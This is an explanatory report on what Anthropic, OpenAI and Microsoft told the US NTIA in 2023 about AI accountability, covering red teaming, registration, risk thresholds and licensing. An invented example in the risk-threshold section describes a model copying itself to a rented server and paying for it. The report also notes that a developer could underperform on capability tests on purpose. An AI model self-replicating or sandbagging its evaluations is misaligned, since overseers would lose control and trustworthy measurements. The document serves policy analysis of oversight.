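# What AI developers told the US Commerce Department about AI accountability in 2023

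## The 2023 request for comment and who answered it

In the spring of 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how the government should hold the makers and users of artificial intelligence to account. Several companies that build the most capable AI models replied, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. They said which duties they wanted the law to impose, which they would accept under conditions, and which they preferred to keep voluntary.

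NTIA published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 13 April. It contained 34 questions, with answers due by 12 June. NTIA promised to draw on the answers to write a report on AI accountability policy, which came out in March 2024.

NTIA could recommend rules for AI but had no power to impose them. By law it advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its programmes concern broadband and radio spectrum. Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024), a comment on a later NTIA inquiry, described the agency as "not a policymaking body". In its 2024 recommendations on audits, NTIA called on other federal agencies to use their existing powers or seek new ones. A company could therefore endorse a legal duty in this docket without making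 that duty much more likely, which matters when reading the more enthusiastic replies.

The request drew more attention than an advisory notice usually gets because of its timing. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March. A House subcommittee had held a hearing on advances in AI on 8 March, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held one on rules for AI on 16 May, and the House science committee followed on 22 June. No US law required developers to test general-purpose models before releasing them. Existing laws covered particular uses. New York City required bias audits of some automated hiring tools, and Colorado required insurers to test their algorithms for discrimination. The European Union's AI Act was still a draft. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, had issued a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework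 in January.

### The terms, in one invented release

NTIA noted in the request that official and academic documents used "assessment" and "audit" in different ways, and it asked commenters for better definitions. Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) found that people were still using "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. To see how these terms differ, suppose that Ostrel, an invented company, plans to train a new model and release it as a chatbot. The model is a *foundation model*, meaning that Ostrel trains it on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. The most capable foundation models at any given time are called *frontier models*.

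Two of the terms can apply before training starts. *Registration* requires Ostrel to tell the government about the planned training run, perhaps including the model's specifications and expected finishing date, but Ostrel may then go ahead. *Licensing* requires Ostrel to wait for permission, which the government can refuse or tie to conditions. Either rule needs a threshold to determine which models it covers. One possible measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

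Once the model exists, Ostrel can run an *evaluation*, any systematic test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, it might ask the chatbot a thousand fixed medical questions and count the correct answers. A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping an amateur break into a hospital's network.

*Red teaming* is less structured. Ostrel gives twenty people two weeks to get that hacking help out of the chatbot by any trick they can think of. The red teaming is external if they come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) explains that red teaming can reveal risks nobody can yet measure, and that OpenAI then builds automated evaluations for some of the risks its red teamers find.

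Ostrel now publishes its results. A *model card* describes only the model, while a *system card* describes the whole product, including the filters and usage rules around the model. Suppose Ostrel reports in its system card that the chatbot refuses 98% of requests for hacking help. An outside firm that checks this figure, or whether Ostrel followed its own written test procedure, is conducting an *audit*. The auditor works from stated criteria, so the result can be a pass or a fail. Red teamers who find nothing have shown much less, since a better team might have found a flaw.

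NTIA's 2023 request for comment used "audit" in a sense that allowed for internal audits, even ones by the team that built the system. NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) reserves the word for independent evaluations. A company that praised "audits" in June 2023 may therefore have meant audits by its own staff.

*Certification* goes a step beyond an audit: an authorised body formally states that the chatbot, or Ostrel as an organisation, meets a named standard. This requires a standard to exist, and NTIA referred in its questions to a "dearth of measurable standards". *Assurance* is reliable evidence that the product is lawful and safe and works as claimed, which a hospital thinking of buying the chatbot would want. If Ostrel keeps its test results to itself, they may help improve the chatbot but give the hospital no assurance.

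### What NTIA asked

NTIA first asked what certifications, audits and assessments are for, and whether their value lies mostly in winning outsiders' trust or in changing how a company works internally. The answer affects the design of any rule, because a check meant to persuade outsiders needs an examiner they trust and results they can see, while a check meant to improve a company's habits can stay confidential. In a sub-question, NTIA asked whether accountability practices can have "meaningful impact in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds", so anyone who answered no was in effect conceding that voluntary measures would not be enough.

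NTIA took no side on whether measures should be voluntary or mandatory, and it added the words "if any" when it mentioned regulation. It asked how the scope of either kind of measure should depend on the risk of the technology or its use, and who should calculate that risk. It also asked whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should carry a quality certificate on release.

In a separate question, NTIA asked at which stages of design, development and deployment a check gives meaningful accountability. It pointed out that the timing of an audit determines what the auditor can find out. In Ostrel's case, an auditor who arrives before training can examine the choice of data but has no chatbot to test, while one who arrives just before release can test the chatbot but cannot see what customers will do with it. NTIA recognized this second difficulty. A customer may use a tool in ways its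 developer never foresaw, and a developer that trains on a customer's data may not know how the customer collected it. When responsibility is split like this, the auditor has to decide whose decisions to examine.

NTIA asked more questions about obstacles than about any of these points. It asked whether trade secrets, non-disclosure agreements and terms of service hinder auditors, and whether the lack of a federal privacy law or a federal AI law was a barrier. It also asked what audits cost, who should pay for them, and how much the shortage of benchmarks limits them. NTIA had already named several obstacles in its introduction, including too little access to systems and their data and too few qualified people. It also warned that an audit with too narrow a scope could create a "false sense" of assurance.

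These obstacles affect some audits more than others. NTIA distinguished "black box" audits, which outsiders conduct without the company's help, from "white box" audits, for which the company opens up its models and processes. Terms of service that forbid probing can stop black box audits. White box audits need the company's consent unless a law compels access, so the question about barriers was also indirectly about requiring companies to give access.

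The last five questions were about government's role. NTIA asked whether rules should apply sector by sector or across the whole economy, and whether they should focus on documentation, on access for auditors and researchers, or on requiring accountability measures. It asked which agency should enforce any federal AI law. It also asked what government should fund, what incentives it could offer, and how uniform the requirements needed to be across the country and abroad.

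None of the 34 questions mentions licensing, registration or red teaming. The possible goals NTIA listed for accountability concerned discrimination, misinformation, privacy, explanation and redress, and the fields of use it considered included hiring, housing, health care and policing. NTIA devoted one question to large language models such as ChatGPT, asking how people could learn what these models were doing inside other companies' products. A developer that wrote about permits for frontier models, or about dangerous capabilities, raised the subject itself. That makes such proposals more revealing, but their absence is weak evidence of a developer's views, especially because NTIA told commenters that they did not have to answer every question.

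The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a think tank, objected in its *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* that NTIA had defined AI very broadly and given too little weight to existing accountability mechanisms. The first objection is fair, because NTIA's definition covered any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes both a CV filter and GPT-4. The second is less fair, since NTIA cited existing examples, including the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance to banks on model risk, and asked what AI policy could learn from finance, privacy and cybersecurity.

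### Who answered

Four days after the deadline, NTIA (2023) announced that it had received roughly 1,447 comments. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the introduction to NTIA's eventual report, puts the total at over 1,440, each read by an NTIA employee. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf. Industry, including trade associations, supplied about 48% of the organisational comments, advocacy groups about 37%, and academic and other research bodies about 15%.

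In *Where are the good policy ideas?*, Imbue, an AI company that had itself submitted a comment, counted the submissions separately. It attributed 1,262 to individuals, 76 to non-profits, 52 to corporations, 31 to industry groups and 27 to academic bodies. The corporations and industry groups total 83, close to the 84 or so business commenters that NTIA's percentages imply. Companies writing in their own name thus made up less than 4% of commenters, and only a handful of them developed frontier models.

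Imbue also reported that corporations and industry groups mostly favoured self-regulation and wanted any regulation to be narrow, while non-profits and academics pressed for enforceable legal standards. Twenty corporations used the exact phrase "risk-based", nineteen to recommend that approach and Imbue to oppose it. Imbue was arguing for its own preference, which was to make companies answer for the harm their products cause, so its reading of the others' motives deserves some caution. Its counts are easier to trust because it published the data behind them.

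About 47% of individual commenters were alarmed that developers of generative AI were training on copyrighted works without the owners' consent, payment or credit, according to *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). That is close to 600 people, more than three times the number of organisations that commented on any subject. This was the most common concern among individual commenters, but copyright was largely outside the inquiry and hardly figured in the exchange between AI developers and NTIA. The U.S. Copyright Office wrote in *USCO Comment to NTIA on AI Accountability* that it understood the questions were not meant to address copyright law specifically, and NTIA said little about intellectual property in its report. Because people chose whether to comment, these figures do not measure public opinion as a poll would.

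### Three grades of commitment

Nearly every developer that wrote to NTIA approved of testing, transparency and outside scrutiny in some form, but approving of a practice is different from asking for a law that requires it. This report therefore grades each proposal separately. A measure counts as *required* if the company asked for a legal duty. It counts as *conditionally supported* if the company wrote that a duty could be appropriate, or named conditions under which it would be. It counts as *left voluntary* if the company only described its own practice or favoured voluntary commitments. One company's comment can contain all three grades.

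How a comment is classified depends largely on its verbs. Anthropic (2023) used the word "mandate" about external red teaming before a model's release, both in its comment and in its public summary, Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, so it was asking for a legal duty. OpenAI wrote that developers "could be required" to obtain a licence for certain models, which counts as conditional support because it leaves open whether they should be. Elsewhere in the same comment, OpenAI wrote "we see a role for" companies making voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before release. That sentence does not call for a legal requirement to test, though it could be misread that way.

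Some wording is harder to classify. OpenAI also said that it supports "the development of" licensing requirements. This does not commit it to any particular version of them, though it sounds firmer than "could be required", and OpenAI went back to "could" when it described what the requirements might contain. When OpenAI wrote that it requires developers and users of its services to comply with existing laws, it was describing its terms of business, not proposing legislation.

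A company may say that a duty would be right only if some fact holds, for instance if future models prove dangerous. Or it may ask for the duty outright but want time to prepare, as Anthropic did when it wanted good external red-teaming options to exist before the mandate took effect. Only the first condition leaves the duty itself in doubt, so a request to delay the start still counts as required.

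## Anthropic: required outside red teaming and registered training runs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for several legal duties on developers of powerful models, and for the government to do substantial work before some of those duties took effect. Its 21-page *AI Accountability Policy Comment* addressed fourteen of NTIA's 34 questions and concentrated on "highly capable and general-purpose" models. It started from the observation that nobody yet had a "robust and comprehensive process" for evaluating such systems.

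Anthropic's proposals roughly separated reporting duties, which a law can impose as soon as it takes effect, from tests, which it cannot sensibly require until they exist. Developers could soon be required to disclose their evaluations and register large training runs. Red teaming by outsiders would become mandatory once enough good testers were available, and evaluation against a risk threshold once researchers had worked out a threshold. Anthropic's first recommendation was for more government spending on evaluation research, on which the later duties would depend.

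For *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, Wei, Moulange and colleagues spent nine person-hours comparing what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported by the summer of 2023. They noted that Anthropic's proposals on red teaming, registration and disclosure would or might need new legislation. They found that all three companies supported red teaming before release, but recorded only Anthropic as wanting the law to require it.

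### Red teaming by outsiders before release

Anthropic wanted external red teaming to be a "precondition" for releasing advanced AI systems, and it proposed two ways to organise the testing. In the centralised version, a third party such as NIST would be in charge. NIST could also keep records of known threats and coordinate the experts, who need both knowledge of a field such as biology and skill at eliciting bad behaviour from a model. In the decentralised version, outside researchers would test the model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the model and receive its answers.

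The choice between these versions matters, though Anthropic discussed it only briefly. If NIST runs the tests, a public body picks the testers and can hold every developer to the same procedure. If researchers work through an API, someone has to decide who gets access, for how long, and with which of the model's safeguards switched off. Anthropic did not say who would make those decisions. If Ostrel, the invented company from the previous section, chose five friendly academics and gave them a week, it could plausibly claim to have met the requirement.

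Anthropic also did not say what should happen when the red teamers succeed. If Ostrel's testers get its chatbot to help with hacking, Ostrel has still met the red-teaming mandate, which on its own requires only that the model be tested. Whether Ostrel must then fix the problem depends on other parts of the scheme, mainly the risk threshold.

Anthropic was firmer about timing. It wanted government and industry to establish high-quality external red teaming before the law required it for release, because the people who could do the work were "almost exclusively" inside private AI labs. If the requirement came too early, developers would have to either delay releases while they waited for the few qualified testers or hire unqualified ones, whose clean reports would be worthless.

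This condition has no deadline, and Anthropic named nobody to decide when it was met, so a law that copied Anthropic's wording would impose a duty with no certain start date. A developer that disliked the duty could argue for years that the available testers were not good enough. It could also help make that true, since the labs employ most of the experts and can outbid a public agency for the rest. Congress could address this by setting a date in advance or by letting NIST decide when the supply of testers was adequate.

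In NTIA's 2024 report, Goodman cited Anthropic first among the commenters who wanted mandatory accountability measures, and cited OpenAI among those who thought voluntary commitments were enough. She also quoted Anthropic on the shortage of red teamers outside the labs. In response, NTIA favoured more federal support for independent auditors and red teamers, through research funding, prizes, computing resources and government hiring. It called how to sequence these efforts "an urgent question for policymakers" but did not answer it.

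Anthropic still supported the idea in June 2026, when it was asking Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (2026).

### Disclosing evaluations

The one requirement Anthropic explicitly wanted "in the near-term" was for companies deploying AI systems to disclose their evaluation methods and results, so that researchers and policymakers could see where existing evaluations fell short. A company would not have to make its methods and results public if doing so would compromise its intellectual property or confidential information.

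This leaves developers a lot of discretion. Anthropic asked for "some disclosure requirements" without listing them, and did not say who would receive the confidential material or rule on claims of confidentiality. More importantly, a duty to disclose evaluations would not require developers to carry them out. If Ostrel tests its chatbot on a thousand medical questions but never tests whether it can help a hacker, it can disclose all its evaluations without revealing anything about hacking. Disclosing the methods would at least let an informed reader notice the missing test.

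A duty to report findings also gives a company a reason not to look very hard. Anthropic seems to have seen this, because it asked for policies that would reward companies for searching out their systems' weaknesses "rather than hiding or downplaying them". It suggested that a carefully tailored liability regime might help by penalising companies that failed to evaluate their systems adequately and to disclose the risks, though it wrote only that such rules "may" provide the incentive. Unlike the disclosure duty, a rule of this kind would penalise Ostrel for skipping the hacking test.

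In the longer term, Anthropic expected agencies such as NIST to establish standards and benchmarks "that companies would comply with". It called these standards "top-down" in its full comment. It omitted that word from the public summary it posted the same week but kept the expectation that companies would comply.

Several other forms of openness remained voluntary. Anthropic promised to publish a model card with every future model. It also planned to publish each publicly released model's "constitution", the written principles it uses in training Claude to behave well, as it had done for Claude v1.3. It recommended guidelines on what all developers should disclose about a model's intended uses, test results and risks, and it wanted industry and government to jointly design a framework for reporting safety incidents. It was open to watermarking, which hides a signal in a model's output so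 that others can trace it, but did not consider it reliable enough to be an accountability measure by itself.

### Registering large training runs

Under the registration proposal, a developer would tell its home country's government about a large training run before starting it. Anthropic suggested 10^26 FLOP as a plausible starting point for the threshold. It reasoned that new capabilities tend to emerge in new and larger models, and that some of these capabilities could raise national security concerns. Regulators who first hear of a model at its release have little time to prepare.

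The entry in the registry could include:

- the model's size
- its type, for example a language model or a "multimodal" one that also handles images or sound
- the total computing power for the run
- the date on which the developer intends to finish
- a safety plan and risk assessment
- procedures for monitoring the run and halting it
- the team members responsible

In a shorter version of the list, Anthropic also mentioned the computing infrastructure.

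The first four items describe the run, and a government could use them to track who is building what. The last three are more demanding because the developer must write down in advance how it will behave. Ostrel might state, for instance, that it will test the half-trained model every two weeks and stop the run if the model can break into a practice network. If the model did so and Ostrel continued the run anyway, regulators could cite the document and the person named in it.

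Anthropic wrote that registration "could require details such as" these, so the list is illustrative. It didn't propose that any agency judge whether a safety plan was good enough. A developer could file a two-sentence plan and start training the same day without approval, which makes registration much easier for developers to accept than licensing.

The public would see very little of the registry. Anthropic wanted legal protections to keep the entries confidential and to guard the collected data against theft and espionage. That is reasonable, since a complete list of the country's frontier training runs would interest any foreign intelligence service. Anthropic accepted that a developer's commitment to register could be public, but journalists and outside researchers would have no way to compare the safety plan with what the developer did. Because each developer would register with its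 own government, US officials would learn about a French company's run only if France told them.

The evidence that Anthropic wanted compulsory registration is slightly weaker than the evidence that it wanted compulsory red teaming. The heading in its full comment is "Require pre-registration for large AI training runs", but its public summary replaces "Require" with "Establish", which could describe a voluntary registry. "Require" seems the better guide to Anthropic's position because it appears in the document filed with the government, and Wei and colleagues also classed registration as a requirement on labs. Goodman described the proposal as "confidential sharing of large training runs with regulators" and cited it as one example of the extra scrutiny that commenters wanted for highly capable models.

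### Stronger measures it suggested exploring

Anthropic wrote that the government "could also explore" a system for tracking and regulating advanced models and the components needed to build them. The system might include a registry of transfers and uses of cutting-edge AI chips, and safety verification of large training runs in addition to registration. The government might also monitor compliance remotely or on site, and track exports of code and *weights* for models above some level of capability. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic also listed "enforcement actions against non compliant developers".

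None of these measures appears in the summary of recommendations at the front of the comment or in the public post. Anthropic raised several concerns about them, including privacy, the burden on developers and the effect on US competitiveness. Later in the same answer, it recommended that government "consider" stricter controls on access to advanced models and their components. Under the three grades used in this report, this is conditional support at most.

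Anthropic asked for mandatory registration but, oddly, mentioned penalties for developers that break the rules only as something to explore. Chip tracking would also help enforce registration, because a government that knows who holds large numbers of advanced chips can ask why one of those companies has registered nothing. Without that knowledge, it depends on developers to report themselves. A statute based only on Anthropic's firm requests would create a registry without inspectors or fines, which dishonest companies could ignore.

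### The risk threshold, step by step

Anthropic's most ambitious proposal was to base safety rules on what a model can do. Researchers would first develop a risk threshold, and then, Anthropic wrote, "we can mandate evaluations for all models against this threshold."

Suppose Ostrel has trained a model called Teal, and researchers have by then agreed on a test for one of the dangers Anthropic named, a model that can upload itself to the internet and earn money there. Ostrel puts Teal on an isolated copy of the internet and gives it ten chances to copy itself to a rented server and pay the bill. The threshold, also invented, is one success in ten.

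Teal fails all ten times, so it is below the threshold. Anthropic thought that existing safety standards would probably be enough for such a model. After someone verifies that Ostrel has complied with those standards, Ostrel deploys Teal.

A year later Ostrel tests Teal 2, which succeeds six times. It is over the threshold, and what happens next depends on Ostrel's safeguards. If the safety assessments and mitigations are insufficient, Anthropic wanted four things to follow:

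1. Ostrel halts deployment.
2. Oversight becomes significantly stronger.
3. Ostrel notifies regulators, who can review the model immediately.
4. Ostrel may deploy only after someone has determined appropriate safeguards.

Ostrel might have to have the same model audited more than once. Anthropic pointed out that a developer can change a system's behaviour without retraining it, for example by removing a classifier that filters out harmful requests or answers. If such a change produced dramatically different results on a capability test, Anthropic thought a new audit might be necessary.

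Anthropic did not say what happens when a model exceeds the threshold but has good safeguards. The natural reading is that Ostrel may release it, which gives Ostrel a strong reason to conclude that its safeguards are good. If Ostrel makes that judgement, regulators hear only about the models it has decided are unsafe. To judge the safeguards themselves, regulators would need to know about every model above the threshold, including those Ostrel considers safe, and Anthropic's procedure does not provide for that. In the public summary, Anthropic also shortened the step about regulators, keeping the notification but dropping the immediate review.

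The threshold procedure would halt only deployment, so Ostrel could still keep Teal 2 for its own staff and go on training its successor. Anthropic did, however, want evaluations during training, directly afterwards and before release, and the registry would contain the developer's own plan for stopping a training run.

For models that are stopped, the procedure is close to licensing. Safeguards have to be settled "before allowing deployment", and if a regulator makes that decision, Ostrel needs government permission to release Teal 2. Anthropic did not describe it as a licence. Unlike in an ordinary licensing system, most developers would never need permission, because their models would stay below the threshold or have adequate safeguards.

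### Who would set the threshold

Anthropic wrote that the threshold should come from "more research and funding into safety evaluations". It said governments should fund the evaluations and help develop them, and that NIST could be a "natural home" for the work. Researchers can use such evaluations to find out that Teal 2 copies itself six times out of ten, but they cannot determine by running more tests whether the public should accept a model that does so once in ten times, or once in a thousand. Anthropic did not say who should decide this.

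NIST would be an awkward choice to set the limit. It is good at measurement and has long written technical standards, but its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, and deciding how much danger a company may impose on the public is a different kind of job. Congress could write the limit into law, but it would struggle to update it as the tests change. A regulator could set and revise the limit under broad instructions from Congress, which is how the US handles many other technical limits.

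Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went somewhat further in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In the extracts in *AI labs' statements on governance*, he suggested that legislation could make tests mandatory for all models and require models to pass them to certain standards before deployment. The June comment had proposed requiring a pass only for models over a future threshold. Amodei proposed that NIST oversee the process. He accepted that rigorous standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". But he, too, described the science of testing as being in its infancy, and he left others to decide what standards models should have to meet.

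Developers would have some influence over the result even if they didn't set the threshold. Anthropic thought that, at least in the near term, auditors could define the goals of an evaluation while companies used their expertise to test their own systems. But a capability test only shows what the testers can get a model to do. If Ostrel's staff don't try hard, Teal 2 might succeed once or not at all, and Ostrel would truthfully report a low score. Anthropic acknowledged the conflict of interest and suggested temporary staff exchanges between auditors and companies as a partial solution.

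The procedure counts as conditionally supported because the duty would begin only after someone had established a threshold, and nobody knew whether or when that would happen. Anthropic clearly wanted it to happen, but a company takes on less immediate risk by asking for a duty that depends on unfinished research than by asking for the same duty to start next year.

### Secure development and control of weights

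Anthropic's request on cybersecurity was much more concrete because the standards already existed. It wanted the government to require "stringent secure software development standards" for frontier AI systems, and it named NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). SLSA helps users confirm where software came from and that nobody has tampered with it.

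Anthropic said that requiring both for AI would oblige developers to assess threats, control access strictly, monitor continuously for new dangers, and document and justify changes. Users and regulators could also trace a system to its developer through a cryptographic signature. Cloud providers already applied some of these standards, so frontier developers were getting part of the benefit. Such a legal requirement would leave Ostrel less discretion than the duties on red teaming or disclosure, because an inspector could compare Ostrel's practices with the published standards.

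Anthropic also wrote that AI labs "should" adopt two-party control of model weights, so that no employee can open or change the weights without a second employee's approval. A thief would then have to corrupt or deceive two people instead of one. Anthropic compared this with the practice of large technology companies, several of which already required two-party, time-limited authorisation for access to critical data. It did not ask for a law requiring labs to do the same.

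Anthropic had treated two-party control as good practice, but within a few months it proposed making multi-party authorisation and secure model development conditions of government contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. The proposal appears in a later statement on model security, also collected in *AI labs' statements on governance*. Anthropic expected such conditions to have an effect "similar to broad market regulation" because frontier developers rent so much of their computing from US cloud companies. It added that regulation might in time be appropriate.

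### Whistleblowers

Anthropic thought that protection for whistleblowers "could prove crucial" to making developers comply with audits and regulation once these existed. This is plausible because so much in the scheme stays confidential. If Ostrel ignores the halting procedure in its registry entry, its own engineers are the most likely to know.

Under the protection Anthropic had in mind, however, employees could report serious violations to a government authority only after they had exhausted "robust internal procedures". This requirement gives the company a chance to correct an honest mistake. It also gives the company warning, and an engineer who believes that management is hiding something may not want to tell management first. A rule that protected only employees who had completed the internal process would not cover someone who went straight to the regulator two days before a dangerous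 release.

Anthropic wanted industry and government to work out these processes together, along with what it called "legal protections for companies". It did not include whistleblower protection in any of its lists of recommendations, and was endorsing the idea more than asking for a particular law.

### What Anthropic did not want the law to require

Anthropic objected most clearly to requirements on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces the answers it does. It considered a rule requiring interpretable models premature, because no developer could comply and nobody knew when one would be able to. There was also no agreed way to measure how interpretable a model is. Anthropic warned governments against accepting "explanations" that sound convincing but give no real insight into a model. A law that required explanations too early would probably produce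 many of these.

Anthropic did say, though, that it might at some point be reasonable to require models above a certain level of capability to be explainable, and that the prospect of such a rule could make labs invest more in the research. It also wanted the government to fund interpretability work at universities, non-profits and companies. Anthropic described itself as a leader in this research, so it stood to gain from the spending. One reader who discussed Anthropic's public summary on the forum LessWrong raised this point, and added that openly published interpretability work might speed up AI progress in general. The possible bias does not weaken the argument against a mandate, because Anthropic was well placed to know that compliance was impossible and was admitting a limit of its own models.

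Anthropic also wanted policymakers to avoid "static standards". It argued that finding out what a model can do was still a research problem, and that auditors and labs should treat it as joint scientific work "rather than a compliance exercise". This fits poorly with the rest of the comment, because a risk threshold is a standard, and it has to stay fixed long enough for Ostrel to tell whether Teal 2 is above it. The government could reconcile the two positions by setting a threshold and revising it every year or so, and Anthropic did limit its objection to "at least in the near-term". But a developer facing a test it disliked could quote the same passage to argue that the test was too rigid.

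Anthropic also objected to laws that would hold developers solely responsible for every harm their models cause. It argued that a developer cannot predict or control all the uses of a general-purpose technology. If a clinic adds its own data to Ostrel's chatbot and sells the result as a symptom checker, the clinic has made decisions Ostrel may not know about. Anthropic wanted liability to depend on how far each party had customised the model, how carefully it had vetted customers and users, and the product's end use. It also suggested exploring a requirement that users label AI-generated content when they post it publicly, though it admitted this would be hard to monitor.

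The argument works well against sole liability, which is an extreme rule, but it is less helpful for deciding how to divide liability between developer and customer. Only the developer controls the model's basic capabilities, and it knows the most about them, so blaming the customer would be unconvincing for some harms, such as detailed help with a weapon. Anthropic's idea of penalising inadequate evaluation partly addresses this, because it holds the developer responsible for work that only the developer could have done.

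The fourth objection was to broad disclosure of proprietary information. Anthropic feared that audits and reports on training runs could expose trade secrets and private data, intensify the race between developers or hostile states, and reveal a system's weaknesses to attackers. It wanted audits to collect only the information needed to verify a system's properties. It mentioned "clean room" audits, in which the auditor has no direct contact with the system's developers, works under a non-disclosure agreement and publishes only high-level findings. It also suggested that companies could certify their own compliance. Self-certification would defeat most of the purpose of an outside check, and is a surprising suggestion in a comment that elsewhere insists on outside red teaming.

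Anthropic also wanted auditors to carry out "robust but lightweight" assessments that catch threats without undermining US competitiveness. The same LessWrong reader called the reference to competitiveness an attempt to appease the US government and worried about loopholes in audits, particularly if an international AI arms race sped up. The worry is justified, because almost any serious finding will delay a release, and a developer can always describe a delay as a loss to foreign rivals. If Congress made competitiveness a test of whether an audit was acceptable, Ostrel could argue against every audit that mattered.

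Anthropic warned against a patchwork of national certifications. It said early versions of the EU's AI Act, for example, would have required companies to use only European data to train products for the European market. It expected such a rule to make systems more biased and less capable. It wanted the US to agree on compatible safety standards with the EU, the Five Eyes intelligence allies and other partners.

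### The antitrust request

Anthropic also asked regulators to issue guidance on how AI companies could coordinate on safety under current antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade.

If Ostrel and two rivals agreed to hold back their next models until all three passed a hacking test, a court could regard the deal as an agreement to restrict output, even if their motive was safety, because customers would wait longer for better products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists output restrictions among the main antitrust concerns about this kind of cooperation, along with price fixing, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. He quotes Anthropic's request and argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter companies even if they would win it.

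Anthropic asked for clarity about existing law, not an exemption from it. This was a modest request, because guidance tells companies how the enforcement agencies read the law but does not bind the courts or stop a private party from suing. Some coordination on "consumer-friendly standards" already seemed possible to Anthropic, which suggests that uncertainty was its main worry. It did not say whether it had joint pauses in mind or only shared tests and standards, which carry less legal risk.

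The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them at the end of the Biden administration without replacing them. On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, which the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, welcomed as timely. In May 2026 the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include clear safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

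## OpenAI and Microsoft: licences for the most capable models

OpenAI and Microsoft considered requiring developers to get a licence to build or release the most capable models. This was a stronger rule than Anthropic's proposal that developers tell the government about large training runs before starting them. Microsoft asked for licences and wanted a new regulator to issue them. OpenAI was more tentative and had only future generations of models in mind.

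The two companies were close partners, so their agreement is weaker evidence of what AI developers in general wanted than agreement between unrelated companies would be. Microsoft made a large investment in OpenAI in 2019, built the supercomputer on which OpenAI developed its GPT models, and sold access to GPT-4 through its cloud service, Azure.

### What OpenAI left voluntary

OpenAI's six-page comment mostly described what the company was already doing. OpenAI published system cards for new systems, and had issued two by June 2023, for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2. It thought that describing the model alone was usually not enough, because a system's effects also depend on things like access controls and monitoring for abuse. It thought outsiders could reasonably expect this information, but did not ask for a law requiring developers to provide it.

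OpenAI's red teamers were its own staff and outsiders it had selected, mostly academic researchers and industry professionals. It also ran automated evaluations, which helped it compare versions of a model and decide which to release. Its examples were tests of how readily a model produced erotic or hateful content, or content related to self-harm. Such tests reveal little about whether a model could help someone break into a hospital's network. OpenAI was still "exploring and building" evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

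OpenAI also had usage policies, and it warned, suspended or banned people who kept breaking them. All these practices were useful, but the law did not require most of them.

The voluntary commitments OpenAI favoured would cover trust and safety and content provenance (recording where content came from), as well as testing before release. Goodman slightly overstated OpenAI's position by counting it among those who thought such commitments would be enough. OpenAI suggested that companies make them "even before new laws are fully implemented", so it could also have wanted the laws.

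OpenAI was also non-committal about independent assessment. It wrote that assessments, including those by third parties, "may be increasingly valuable" as models improved. It listed unsolved problems: how to choose assessors with the right expertise and incentives, what to assess a model against, and how to allow for later changes to the system. It did not propose making assessments mandatory.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had taken a firmer position in Senate testimony a month earlier, on 16 May. He called for a new agency to license the most capable models and said he would also require independent audits. OpenAI kept a version of the licensing proposal in its comment but not the audit requirement. Audits were among the practices NTIA was considering, however, and OpenAI wrote that many of those practices could be suitable conditions for a licence.

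### The licence OpenAI described

OpenAI said that future models may have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. If they do, it said, their developers should face requirements to match, which could include a licence to create models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe".

Suppose that Ostrel's Teal is the most capable model that anyone has shown to be safe. Ostrel and its rivals need a licence to train a more capable model, but a rival can match Teal without one. If Ostrel later shows that Teal's successor is safe, other companies can build equally capable models without a licence.

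This rule would burden the leading developers more than those trying to catch up, but it has several gaps. Ostrel would have to predict how capable a model will be before training it. OpenAI called the scale of a developer's computing resources a "promising basis" for deciding which developers should face extra expectations, so regulators might be able to use computing power instead of a prediction. OpenAI did not say who would decide that a model was safe, or by what test. Regulators might also learn little about an equally capable rival from finding that Teal is safe. Teal may be safe only because Ostrel trained it to refuse dangerous requests and filters its answers, and a rival that did neither would not need a licence either.

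Licensees "could be required" to assess risks before deployment and to adopt state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards. The licence is for creating models, but these conditions mostly concern releasing them. OpenAI did not say what Ostrel would have to show to get a licence, or whether a bad risk assessment would stop it from releasing the model.

On one possible reading, the government would license the company, as it licenses a bank, and withdraw the licence if the company behaved badly. This would be easier to run than approving every model, but regulators might learn that a licensee was careless only after it had trained something dangerous.

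OpenAI also raised the idea of licensing computing providers, which it thought could be "a powerful complementary tool for enforcement". It gave no details, but if a data centre would lose its own licence for renting thousands of chips to an unlicensed developer, Ostrel couldn't easily avoid the system by keeping quiet about its plans.

OpenAI was even more hesitant about registration, writing that it "could be appropriate to consider" disclosure and registration for training runs likely to produce highly capable models. It gave reasons similar to Anthropic's but did not suggest a threshold or list what a registry entry might contain. Registration therefore counts as conditionally supported, like licensing.

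### Microsoft's licences and new regulator

Microsoft set out its position on 25 May 2023, before it wrote to NTIA. Its policy paper *Governing AI*, with a foreword by company president Brad Smith, endorsed Altman's call for licensing and supported "the establishment of a new regulator" to oversee it.

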